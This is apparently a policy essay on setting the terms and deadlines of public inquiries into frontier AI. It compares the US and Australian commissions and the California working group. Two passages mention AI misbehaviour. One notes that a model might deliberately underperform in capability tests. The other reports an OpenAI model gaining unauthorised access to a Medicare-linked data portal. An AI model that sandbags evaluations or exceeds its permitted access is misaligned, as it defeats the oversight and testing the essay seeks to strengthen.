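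9. Confidential material: The Commission will hear trade secrets and security material in private. It may leave a detail out of its report only if publication would cause serious harm that outweighs the public interest. It will publish the related finding and the general reason for the omission.

10. Budget and staff: The Government will set aside a fixed part of the budget for technical staff and testing, which the Commission may not spend on legal costs. The Commission will choose and direct any staff it borrows from public bodies.

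11. Independence from ministers: Ministers and their advisers may comment on draft recommendations only in a public consultation. Named security officials may check the final draft for harmful disclosures within ten working days. The Commission will publish the number of changes they requested and the number it made.

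## Setting the reporting date

An inquiry with excellent terms of reference can still report too late for anyone to use its findings. UK statutory inquiries that published a final report in the five years to early 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government. An AI inquiry that took five years and reported today would have heard its first evidence about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

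A review of frontier AI should be much faster than that. Nine months is probably long enough to advise on new laws, but reconstructing an incident inside a foreign company is likely to take longer and should have a separate date. Even in a quick review, some evidence will be out of date by the time the government replies, so the commissioners need to work out early which findings will last.

### What a date is good for

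Commissioners with a fixed date have to decide early what to leave out. By contrast, ministers gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry no final date and a very broad remit, with 37 sub-clauses under the first of its two aims, and the chair divided the work into ten modules. The Institute for Government doesn't expect the last module to report until 2027, about five years after the inquiry began. The Dutch Safety Board covered the pandemic in three separate inquiries between June 2020 and October 2023, although as a permanent body it didn't have to recruit staff first.

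An early report also reaches ministers while they still care about the subject, and often while the minister who asked for it is still in post, as happened with the Soham inquiry.

A reporting date also lets outsiders show when an inquiry is late. This matters for frontier AI because a government that doesn't want to regulate can point to an ongoing inquiry as a reason to wait.

### What a date costs

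A short inquiry collects less evidence and consults fewer people. The Grenfell inquiry held almost 400 days of public hearings, whereas a nine-month inquiry has fewer than 200 working days, including the time to write the report. Hearings are the easiest thing to cut. The Dutch Covid inquiries held none in public, and Lawrence Freedman, who sat on the Iraq inquiry, thought the UK's Covid inquiry could gather most of its evidence without them.

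Shortening the consultation does more harm, because it tends to favour the companies the inquiry is examining. An AI company has policy staff who can write a good submission in a week, but a hospital or small charity may need two months.

A fixed date also makes obstruction easier. Suppose a company takes eight weeks to answer each request for documents, and the inquiry needs three rounds of requests to understand one incident. That takes 24 of the 39 weeks in a nine-month inquiry. These delays might keep an embarrassing finding out of the report, whereas without a fixed date they would only postpone it.

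The inquiry can reduce this problem by requesting information early. Within a week of starting work, UEFA's review of the disorder at the 2022 Champions League final asked about 30 organisations for written statements of their position and gave them 14 days to reply. In its first week, an AI inquiry could ask each developer to list the safety tests it had run and the incidents it had recorded. Developers could produce this list much faster than the documents themselves, and the inquiry could use it to decide which documents to request.

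### How far dates slip

Paul Scully, the minister responsible for the Post Office inquiry when the government announced it in 2020, wanted it to be non-statutory "purely and simply for speed". It was originally due to report in autumn 2022. The government then had to convert it into a statutory inquiry, and it was still running in December 2025. McKee and Pannell, in *Public inquiry reform must be targeted at the right problems*, attribute the delay partly to the government and other organisations not being ready to respond to the inquiry.

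The Iraq inquiry overran by even more. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, expected it to take about a year when he announced it in 2009, but it took seven. The inquiry and the Cabinet Office spent a good part of that time arguing about whether to publish Tony Blair's notes to President Bush. In both cases the government wanted a quick report but was one of the slowest witnesses to provide evidence.

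But the five-year average is a poor forecast of how long an AI review would take. It covers only finished inquiries, so it leaves out the undercover policing inquiry, which has been running since 2015. It also includes some very large investigations of past wrongdoing, which need far more witnesses than a policy review.

New Zealand's inquiries are usually quicker. Since 2013 its ministers have chosen between three types of inquiry, with detailed official guidance on which one suits the problem. According to the Institute for Government, ten government inquiries, the smallest type, took 10 months on average, and three royal commissions took 20. A fourth royal commission, on the abuse of people in care, took seven years. The institute lists it separately, and including it would raise the average for royal commissions to three years. New Zealand seems to get quick reports mainly by giving most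 inquiries a manageable subject, and an inquiry into a huge subject can still be very slow.

#### The British argument about deadlines

The House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee proposed that ministers consider putting an indicative deadline in an inquiry's terms of reference, and that the chair need the minister's permission to go past it. In February 2025 the UK Government marked the proposal as accepted, but agreed only that a deadline may be appropriate "in some circumstances". It added that the date may need revising because nobody knows at the start how many witnesses there will be. It asked chairs to be open about their progress, but didn't mention needing permission to extend the deadline.

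Later that year the government limited its inquiry into grooming gangs to three years and £65 million. McKee and Pannell call limits like these "simply a sticking plaster" if ministers don't address the causes of delay. They think delay comes mainly from how ministers set up an inquiry, when they avoid hard choices about its purpose and promise far more than it can deliver.

McKee and Pannell are right that a date can't make an unprepared department hand over its files. That is a reason not to rely on a date alone, but an AI inquiry could combine one with a narrow scope and early requests for evidence. A date also makes it harder for ministers to avoid the choices McKee and Pannell want them to make, because an inquiry can't investigate everything in nine months.

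The terms of reference should say what date the deadline is counted from. The government announced the grooming gangs inquiry in June 2025, two candidates for chair withdrew, and six months later it still hadn't published the terms. The Covid inquiry's terms took more than 13 months. If a nine-month AI inquiry's deadline ran from the announcement, delays like these would use up most or all of its time. Counting from the day the government appoints the chair would be better, with a separate limit of perhaps two months for making that appointment.

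### A short review that reported on time

The UK's review of nuclear regulation shows that a policy review can meet a short deadline. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it on 6 February 2025 and in April chose the economist John Fingleton to lead it. The government promised the final report for the autumn, and Fingleton delivered it in November, about six months after the formal appointment of his five-member taskforce.

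Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) shows where the taskforce saved time. The first call for evidence closed on 19 May, before the taskforce formally started work. The energy and defence ministries supplied its staff. The taskforce drew on earlier reviews, and its scope left out nuclear fusion, nuclear security and the safeguards against diverting nuclear material to weapons. On 11 August it published an interim report with its early thinking and a second round of questions, so people had a chance to object before the final version.

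The taskforce also took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, academics at the University of Sussex, object that the review never compares nuclear power with its alternatives, and that readers can't easily check the evidence behind its claims about excessive caution. Fingleton explains that the taskforce left citations of the consultation responses out of the main text partly so that people would speak openly.

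Their first objection is about the remit, and a longer review with the same remit would have had the same gap. A government that has already decided to build reactors can reasonably ask how to regulate them. But a similar assumption would do more damage in a frontier AI review. If ministers told the commissioners to take the rapid development of AI as given, the commissioners couldn't ask whether some models are too dangerous to train. The objection about evidence applies to any short review, and an AI inquiry should publish as much of its evidence as it safely can.

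#### What had happened a year later

The chancellor accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in the same month. In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* set dates for many of them. For example, an expert panel on how to judge risk would report by June, and regulators would publish new guidance in December. The government promised to implement all the recommendations by the end of 2027, if Parliament had time to pass the necessary laws.

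The government has been slower to implement the recommendations than it was to accept them. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that at the end of September the think tank Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the 47. Departments were behind even on their own revised timetables, and some important clarifications were more than 90 days late.

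The regulators could make some changes without waiting for Parliament. The Office for Nuclear Regulation now acts as interim lead regulator and has brought the other regulators together to choose priority projects (Innovation News Network, *Reforming nuclear regulation*, 2026). In September it and the Environment Agency told ministers what else they had changed or planned to change (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). But the review's most ambitious proposal, a commission to settle disagreements between regulators, still needs legislation. In November the government was still aiming for the end of 2027 (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

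With a year left, it would be unfair to call this a failure, and "significant headway" is one think tank's judgement. The short deadline helped get a quick answer from the government but couldn't speed up the departments afterwards. Outsiders can tell that particular items are 90 days late only because the government published dates for them. An AI inquiry should also ask for a dated plan, since the deadline for its own report doesn't set a date for ministers to act.

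### How quickly evidence about AI goes stale

In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

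The index measures how well an agent can carry out a whole project. It doesn't measure danger, but that ability would matter to an attacker as well as an employer. An inquiry that opened at the start of November 2025 would have read in its first briefing that agents failed at nearly all such projects. If it had nine months to work, it would have reported at the end of July 2026. By mid-November, the success rate in that briefing would have been too low by a factor of more than 16.

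Updating the figure just before publication would have helped only briefly. Anthropic's table lists a score of about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was available in September. A report that quoted that score in September would have been off by half within about two months.

A two-year inquiry that opened on the same day would still be taking evidence now. It could correct its early assumptions, which is an advantage over the nine-month version. But it would be under pressure to commission new tests every time a company released a model, and might find it hard to stop. A five-year inquiry would have until late 2030 to report, by which time its first two or three years of technical evidence would probably be useful only as history.

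The UK AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks that models can dependably finish was doubling every five months. If that rate continued, the length would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/5 over *m* months. The table applies this rough calculation to three UK inquiries that all open in January 2027.

| Length of inquiry | Report due | Growth in task length by then | Time left before the latest possible general election |
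|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | October 2027 | About 3.5 times | About 22 months |
| Two years | January 2029 | About 28 times | About 7 months |
| Five years | January 2032 | About 4,000 times | None, as the election will have passed |

The last row is unreliable as a forecast, because a trend that has held for two years may not hold for seven, and the newest models were already ahead of it. The calculation mainly shows how little an inquiry can know at the start about the models that will exist when it reports.

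The evidence also goes out of date while the government decides how to respond. In the nuclear review, almost ten months passed between the end of the first call for evidence and the government's full response. At the same five-month doubling time, the tasks AI models could finish would have become about four times as long in that period.

#### Findings that last

Many of the most useful findings don't depend on how capable the latest model is.

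| Finding | How long it is likely to hold | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on a test of ability | Weeks or months | A new model |
| Whether a safeguard prevents misuse | Months | A new model, or a new way around the safeguard |
| What happened in a past incident | Indefinitely | New evidence |
| Which legal powers the government lacks | Until the law changes | A new law or court ruling |
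| Who must disclose test results and incidents, and to whom | Years | A new kind of developer, or a badly chosen threshold |

A rule that developers must report serious incidents to a named public body within 72 hours would have made sense when the best agent scored 2.5%, and it still does. The weak point is usually the definition of who must obey it. The EU's *AI Act* presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations to train it. That number could easily become a bad guide to risk as training methods improve, so the Act lets the European Commission change it without a new law. An inquiry could likewise recommend a lasting duty to disclose, with a threshold that officials can update.

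The capability figures will be out of date under any practical deadline, so they are a poor basis for choosing the date. The better reason for a short inquiry is that governments need the more lasting recommendations soon, and waiting four more years is unlikely to improve them much.

### Choosing a date around elections

An inquiry that starts soon after an election and reports in the first half of the term is most likely to leave ministers enough time to pass a law. In the UK example, the nine-month inquiry would report up to 22 months before the next election, which must be held by August 2029. The two-year inquiry would leave at most seven months, which is very little time to consult, draft a bill and get it through both houses. A prime minister can also call an election early, which would shorten both periods.

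South Australia's reporting date of 1 July 2027 is well over two years before the next state election. But the federal government, which would have to pass the most relevant laws, will probably face an election by mid-2028.

Reporting shortly before an election can work if the parties compete to support the report. The 9/11 Commission published its findings in July 2004, during a presidential campaign. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, endorsed its recommendations within days, and President Bush backed the creation of a national intelligence director less than two weeks after publication. The commission was in an unusually strong position because its members, who came from both parties, were unanimous and voters cared about the subject. A report on how developers should test AI models is less likely to become a campaign issue, and if it does, one party may oppose it.

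Bush gave the Robb-Silberman Commission, on intelligence about Iraqi weapons, a reporting date of 31 March 2005, nearly five months after the same election. This spared him an embarrassing report during the campaign, and critics complained about it. But the commission reported at the start of a new term, which gave Bush plenty of time to push through the reorganisations it recommended. These two cases suggest that a commission can succeed on either side of an election. They can't show which side is better, because the commissions differed in many other ways.

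When an inquiry runs across an election, it is hard to predict how the new government will receive its findings. The Covid inquiry published its first report, on the UK's pandemic preparedness, two weeks after the general election of July 2024. The new ministers could accept its criticism of their predecessors without much embarrassment, and the same was true of the interim findings on the Care Quality Commission that month. New ministers may be less receptive to an AI report if acting on it would mean spending money or confronting companies they hope will invest in the country.

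Leaders also change between elections, and no inquiry can plan for that. Starmer's government had already published its full response to the nuclear review when Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026. Stirling and Johnstone, who would like Burnham to change course, report that he has kept to the same policy. The published plan may have made continuity easier, though Burnham may simply agree with it.

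### What to do when one date isn't enough

If an inquiry publishes only a final report, it can't make any recommendations until all its evidence is in. An interim report lets the government act earlier on what the inquiry has already found. The UK Government says interim reports have helped it to learn lessons sooner, and has promised that its guidance will make ministers consider interim reports for new inquiries.

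Interim reports also have drawbacks. Writing one takes staff away from the main investigation, and a nine-month inquiry hardly has time to do that twice. Companies also learn from it which proposals to lobby against. That is acceptable if they have to lobby in public, and the inquiry may learn about a practical problem in time to fix it. For frontier AI, an interim report after about four months should list the legal powers the government lacks. Lawyers can identify these without any documents from developers, and officials could start drafting a bill.

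Phased reports go further, because each one is final on its part of the subject. The Canadian inquiry into contaminated drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, reported first on what had gone wrong in the town and then on how to protect water across the province. An AI inquiry might do better to reverse the order. If its policy report came first, a company that was slow to hand over incident records couldn't delay the recommendations about new laws. But the commissioners would be giving policy advice before they fully understood the incidents, so the second report should be able to correct the first.

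Phases can also reduce the pressure to finish an inquiry, because another report comes out every year or so. The Covid inquiry's ten modules have produced useful reports, but they haven't made the whole inquiry short. Two phases are probably enough for frontier AI, with dates for both set in the original terms of reference.

Some inquiries will have good reasons for needing more time. The 9/11 Commission asked for an extension in January 2004, partly because of long waits for documents from the administration. House Speaker Dennis Hastert resisted at first, but Congress then allowed two more months. The argument was public, so voters could judge whether the commission or the administration was to blame for the delay.

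The Lords committee's version, in which the minister decides, is riskier. A minister who expects criticism could refuse an extension to keep a finding out of the report, or grant one to delay the report until after an election. It would be better for the chair to decide on extensions, up to a fixed limit, and publish the reasons and the names of any late witnesses. A company would then gain much less by stalling, because the finding could still appear three months later with an account of the delay.

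#### Recommendations that wait for a capability

An inquiry can also tie a recommendation to what models can do instead of to a date. In November 2025, when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%, a commission worried about AI agents might have proposed that the government review its rules on them in 2030, which would have sounded prudent. If it had instead proposed a review as soon as any agent passed 25%, the government would have had to start by November 2026.

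For serious risks, the trigger would have to be a more relevant test, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network without help. Once a model passed, the developer might have to strengthen its security before using the model further. Several AI companies already have similar safety policies, but they choose the thresholds themselves and can change them.

Capability triggers have serious problems. Researchers don't have reliable tests for every danger, and a model might perform worse in a test than in use, either because the testers haven't found the best way to prompt it or because it is deliberately holding back. A trigger that counts only released models would miss one that a company is using internally. The inquiry will have closed by the time testing is needed, so a permanent body has to run the test and announce the result. A date is still safer for some risks,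 so the recommendation could require action when a model passes the test or after 18 months, whichever comes first.

For a national inquiry into frontier AI with power to compel evidence, a clause on timing could read:

12. Reporting dates: The Commission will publish an interim report within four months of the chair's appointment, its advice on law and regulation within nine months, and its account of past incidents within 15 months. The chair may extend each of the last two dates once, by up to three months, and will publish the reasons and the name of any person whose late evidence contributed to the delay. The Commission will give the date of the evidence for every finding about what AI models can do. If a recommendation depends on a capability, the Commission will name the test, the result that should trigger action, the public body that should run the test and the latest date for acting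 if no model has passed it.

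## What became of AI reviews that had a deadline

Some of the main proposals from two American reviews of AI became law within months. The Australian government took 16 months to reply to a Senate committee, then declined to pass the law at the centre of the committee's report. A second Australian committee reported last month, two weeks after the prime minister announced the regulator the committee wanted.

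The American bodies were fairly close to fixed-term inquiries, because their members were outside experts and both disbanded after reporting. The Australian bodies are parliamentary committees run by politicians, so they are a weaker guide to what a royal commission could achieve. South Australia's royal commission would be a better comparison, but it doesn't report until July 2027.

### The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

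Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defence bill that President Trump signed in August 2018. Elise Stefanik, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, had introduced a bill for it that March. The commission's job was to work out what the United States needed to do to develop AI for defence and national security, so it spent much more time on competition with China than on the dangers of the most capable models.

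Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice-chairman. The others included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business and senior AI staff from Microsoft and Google. All of these companies sold technology to the government or hoped to. The commission held its meetings in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled that it had to release records and open its meetings.

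#### How its proposals got into law

The commission timed its work unusually well for Congress. It published batches of recommendations during 2020 instead of saving them all for the end, so the armed services committees could use them while writing that year's defence bill, the same bill that carried 25 recommendations from the cybersecurity commission. The final report came out on 1 March 2021, early in the preparation of the next defence bill.

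The final report also included draft legislative text for many of its proposals. Congressional aides could start from that text, which saves weeks of work and makes a proposal's meaning less likely to be lost when it is written into a bill. Leaders of the committees that would receive the text had appointed some of the commissioners.

Congress had planned to close the commission in October 2020 but gave it another year. The commission therefore had seven months after its final report to brief members of Congress and answer questions, compared with 30 days for the 9/11 Commission.

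| What the commission wanted | What the government did | Where it stood by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's AI centre to answer to the department's top leadership | Congress required this in January 2021 | The Pentagon merged the centre into a larger office in 2022 and moved that office down a level in 2025 |
| Shared computing power for AI researchers | Congress set up a task force in January 2021, and a pilot opened in January 2024 | Running, but without a law to make it permanent |
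| Subsidies and a tax credit for making computer chips | Congress authorised subsidies in January 2021, then funded them and added a 25% credit in 2022 | In force, and Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025 |
| A new agency to fund technology | Congress created a technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation in 2022 | In law, in this smaller form |
| A White House technology council led by the vice president | Nothing | Not created |
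| A university to train technical staff for government | Nothing | Not created |
| US$32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Smaller increases | Far below the target |

It is hard to count meaningfully how many of the commission's recommendations Congress enacted, because the commission revised and repeated some of them from one batch to the next, and Congress often passed only part of a proposal or asked for a study where the commission had wanted a programme. For example, the computing task force could count as a success in 2021, but the commission wanted computers for researchers, who waited three more years for a pilot.

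The commission doesn't deserve all the credit for the successes either. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced the chip subsidies as a bill in June 2020, and chipmakers lobbied hard for them. Universities were campaigning for the shared computing power at the same time. The commission probably made these ideas easier to support by presenting them as a matter of national security, but some would very likely have passed without the commission.

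Only some of the changes lasted. Money for chip factories has survived two changes of president, probably because the companies and states that receive it would fight to keep it. The Pentagon's reporting line was easier to undo, since no one outside the department had much reason to defend it.

Almost everything in the table gave someone money, computers or a better position in the bureaucracy. The closest thing to a safety measure in the January 2021 bill was an instruction to the government's standards institute to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The commission is therefore good evidence that an AI inquiry can get Congress to spend and reorganise, but much weaker evidence that an inquiry can stop a company from releasing a model.

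### The California working group

California's review is more relevant, because it dealt with frontier models and the resulting law imposed duties on the companies that build them. In September 2024 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, pay for outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Newsom objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He announced at the same time that a group of experts would help the state find a better approach.

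Three academics led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the vetoed bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group couldn't compel evidence. It had no legal deadline, but the legislature would finish for the year in mid-September 2025, so a report after the summer would have missed the session.

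The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments for about three weeks and released the final version on 17 June. It set out principles and did not endorse or oppose any bill. Its main argument was that governments know too little about what developers do, so the law should start by making developers disclose more. The group also wanted whistleblower protection, independent testing, an incident reporting system, and thresholds that officials could adjust as the technology changed.

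#### What entered Senate Bill 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the vetoed bill, introduced Senate Bill 53 in January 2025. By late February, before even the draft report came out, the new bill included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both taken from his earlier bill. In July he added disclosure and incident reporting, and said he was following the working group. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September and Newsom signed it on 29 September, 15 weeks after the final report.

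| What the working group favoured | In the bill before the report? | In the law as signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety practices and risk assessments | No | Yes, with the fullest duties on the largest developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but mainly for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Reporting of incidents | No | Yes, to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger |
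| Independent testing, with legal protection for the testers | No | Mostly not. Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but don't have to use any |
| Disclosure of where training data came from | No | No, although a separate state law covers some of this |
| Adjustable thresholds | No | Partly. A state department proposes updates each year, but legislators have to pass them |

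The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 basic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above US$500 million. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to US$1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company of that size, so publicity may be the more effective deterrent.

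Independent testing was the biggest loss. A version of the bill from that summer would have required large developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in the last weeks of the session. Under the remaining provisions, companies mostly have to publish what they already say they do. This is useful, particularly because a company can now be penalized for breaking its own published safety rules, but companies still choose how strict those rules are.

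#### Cause or cover

The working group was not the reason California had an AI safety bill. Wiener had written one before the group existed and would probably have kept trying to pass one without it. Several of the group's other ideas also resemble parts of the vetoed bill, which included rules on safety plans and incidents.

The timing suggests that the report still affected the law in two ways. Wiener's bill was narrow in February and became a disclosure law only after the group had recommended disclosure. The report also gave Newsom political cover to sign. He had rejected Wiener's previous bill a year earlier, and could now point to a report from experts he had chosen himself, one of whom had opposed that bill.

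At least one other event that summer had an important influence on the bill. Republicans in Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and on 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Wiener expanded his bill eight days later. If the Senate had voted to keep the ban, the report might have led to nothing.

### The Australian Senate committee on adopting AI

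The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024 to study the opportunities and effects of AI in the country. According to Parliament's membership records, the committee had six members, with two from the governing Labor Party, two from the opposition Coalition, one Green and the independent David Pocock. The committee published an interim report on elections in October and its final report in November.

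The main proposal in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was a new law to regulate high-risk uses of AI throughout the economy. The government had already put this out for consultation that September, as the most ambitious of three options. The committee added that the law's list of high-risk uses should explicitly include general-purpose models such as large language models, the technology behind chatbots. This addition was the part most relevant to frontier AI.

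The committee disagreed about its central recommendation. In *Dissenting report*, the Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, accepted an AI law only as a last resort, to fill gaps that changes to existing laws couldn't. They also attacked the government for doing "absolutely nothing" in the ten months since its own industry department had said existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI. The opposition therefore wanted action, but it gave ministers little reason to think it would vote for the law the committee recommended.

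#### What the government accepted and refused

The Senate expects governments to respond to its committees within three months. The Australian Government (2026) took 16 months, a period that included a general election. Its response of 1 April 2026 answered by theme and did not state which of the 13 recommendations it accepted, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Recommendation | Coalition senators | What the reply amounts to |
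|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Pass an AI law, define high-risk uses and include general-purpose models | Last resort only, and no need for a list | Refused. Existing laws will "remain the foundation" |
| 4. Increase support for Australian AI | Agreed it was important | Accepted, with a list of grants and programmes |
| 5. Treat AI that affects workers' rights as high-risk | Opposed | Refused, since there will be no such category |
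| 6. Apply workplace safety law to AI risks | Supported, for genuine safety risks | Left to a review already under way |
| 7. Consult workers and employers | Supported | Accepted |
| 8. Keep consulting creators about the use of their work | Opposed breaches of copyright | Accepted |
| 9. Make developers disclose and pay for copyrighted training material | Wanted developers to be open | No commitment, though the government ruled out a copyright exemption for data mining |
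| 10. Consult on how to pay creators | Supported | Accepted |
| 11. Give people a right to ask how automated decisions were made | Waiting for a consultation | Partly accepted. A disclosure duty starts on 10 December 2026, but the right is still under consideration |
| 12. Carry out the Robodebt commission's advice on automated decisions | Waiting for a consultation | Already accepted, but the legal framework is unfinished |
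| 13. Coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure | Supported | Accepted, through voluntary principles |

On this reading the government accepted five of the 13 recommendations, refused four and left four partly done or undecided. The five it accepted asked it to consult, coordinate or continue something it was already doing. It refused every recommendation that would have created a new category of regulated AI. A minister could still fairly say that nine of the 13 had been accepted or were under way.

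Some of the progress also did not result from the committee's work. The duty to disclose automated decisions comes from a privacy bill that the government introduced before the final report came out. The work on Recommendation 12 follows from a royal commission that reported in 2023. The committee repeated that commission's recommendation, and the work still isn't finished.

The delay made part of the interim report useless. The committee had asked for voluntary codes on labelling AI-generated content before the next federal election, which took place in May 2025, 11 months before the government replied. It had also asked for a review of political deepfakes in time to legislate before the election after that. In its reply, the government pointed to a bill it had introduced in 2024 and said it would consider changes after another parliamentary inquiry.

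The reply also relied on outdated evidence about jobs. It cited an official study "based on the capabilities of GPT-4", a model OpenAI had released three years earlier, in March 2023, and said on that basis that the largest effects on employment were at least a decade away. The study may turn out to be right, but the capabilities of such an old model are weak evidence for that forecast.

Ed Husic, the committee's most likely sponsor, left the industry ministry after the 2025 election, between the committee's report and the government's reply. As minister, he had put the three options out for consultation. In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws. It chose to fund an AI Safety Institute with A$29.8 million over four years, and in its April reply it stressed that the institute "will not be a regulator".

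Seven months later the government announced one anyway.

### The Australian joint committee

Both houses of parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The Coalition had proposed the committee. The Liberal Party welcomed the government's support in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, which listed national security, productivity, living standards and the adequacy of existing laws among the committee's subjects. The committee had until 30 November to report.

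The timetable was extremely tight for such a wide subject. The public had only 16 working days to make submissions on 14 terms of reference, according to a petition hosted by GetUp, a campaigning group. The petition also suggested, without direct evidence, that the two main parties had already settled the findings, but a committee with so little time does have to rely on what its members and the government already think.

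#### The breach and the October letter

In September, a few weeks after the committee started, Australians learned that in June an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee at a hearing in October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

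On 12 October the committee sent the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, its early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models from any company that trained them in Australia, an immediate review of how the government protected its data, and a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI.

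Senator Pocock said the prime minister's office had checked and marked up this letter in advance. He also told the AAP news agency that he feared the committee's work was "being used to serve a political purpose". The co-chairs, Jo Briskey and Jonno Duniam, denied that the committee had lost its independence. Briskey said it was about "getting above politics", and that the members had reached consensus on the letter even though some disagreed with the overall approach. The Queenslander quotes neither of them disputing that the mark-ups existed.

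If the prime minister's office did help shape the letter, any later match between the letter and government policy is weak evidence that the committee influenced the government, because the government could have influenced the committee.

#### A regulator before the final report

On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them. Companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. All of this needs legislation, and the regulator does not yet exist.

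The committee's final report followed about two weeks later, with more than 40 recommendations. One was for an AI Safety Regulator, and the report acknowledged that the prime minister had already announced his plan, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted. The others range widely:

- a permanent parliamentary committee to watch AI
- early access to frontier models for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency
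- payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that don't comply
- earlier consultation with staff before an employer introduces AI
- help for small businesses that want to use AI

The report also supports building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, with some computing capacity reserved for domestic use and conditions on the companies that do the training, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. This could increase the government's influence over developers, because a company with an expensive data centre in the country has something to lose. It would also give the government a reason to keep those companies happy.

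Technology companies mostly welcomed the report, though several asked for more practical detail. Justin Allen of the security firm Huntress said in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* that early access for the intelligence agency was a smart move, but would help only if its warnings reached the businesses under attack. His point applies to most recommendations about access, because they give an official information that someone still has to act on.

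Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia (CPA) newspaper, reports that he found the committee silent or too weak on several important issues and accused the main parties of putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He called for a 5% levy on data centre revenue and a pause on new approvals until strict rules were in place. The committee was bipartisan but did not satisfy everyone in parliament. This matters more in the Senate, where the government often needs votes from outside the two main parties.

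#### What changed the government's mind

The government had at least four possible reasons to announce a regulator: the committee's letter, a separate review by the prime minister's own department, the breach itself, and the national standards for AI that the government had announced before the committee existed. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Charlton, Albanese and Ayres, presented those standards as a way to capture the benefits of AI and keep people safe.

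Albanese's department, PM&C, had started its review in September because of the breach, and published it on the day he announced the regulator. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI's disclosure had been too slow and that the government's own procedures were designed for malicious hackers, not for an AI system that misbehaves. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

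The government's acceptance of every recommendation on the day of publication is less impressive than it sounds. The review asked it to "consider" mandatory reporting and "explore" exchanging staff with AI companies, which a government can do without changing anything. The department was also unlikely to publish advice that the prime minister meant to reject. However, the government went further than the review on reporting by promising to make it mandatory.

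The breach was probably the main cause of the government's decision to act. In April, when it already had a Senate report, the government refused a new AI law, but by November it wanted one. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes the plan as the government's response to the incident, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) connects it to wider unease after a series of hacking incidents at AI companies. The joint committee may have affected the details and reassured ministers that the opposition wouldn't fight the idea. It can't have been essential to the decision, because the department's review would have brought mandatory reporting to Albanese anyway.

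This fits Tama's finding that American commissions achieve more after a crisis. The Hart-Rudman commission's plan for homeland security was not acted on until after the attacks of September 2001. Similarly, the Senate committee proposed new rules that would cover general-purpose models, and the government ignored the idea until an incident made a version of it attractive. The new plan is narrower because it targets frontier developers and leaves high-risk uses in the rest of the economy to existing laws.

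Parliament has been slower to make its own oversight permanent. *List of recommendations*, from an earlier Parliament of Australia inquiry, proposed a statutory joint committee on AI to provide "effective and continuous" oversight. In August, Parliament instead created a temporary committee with about three months to report, and that committee has now asked for a permanent one.

### Comparing the four
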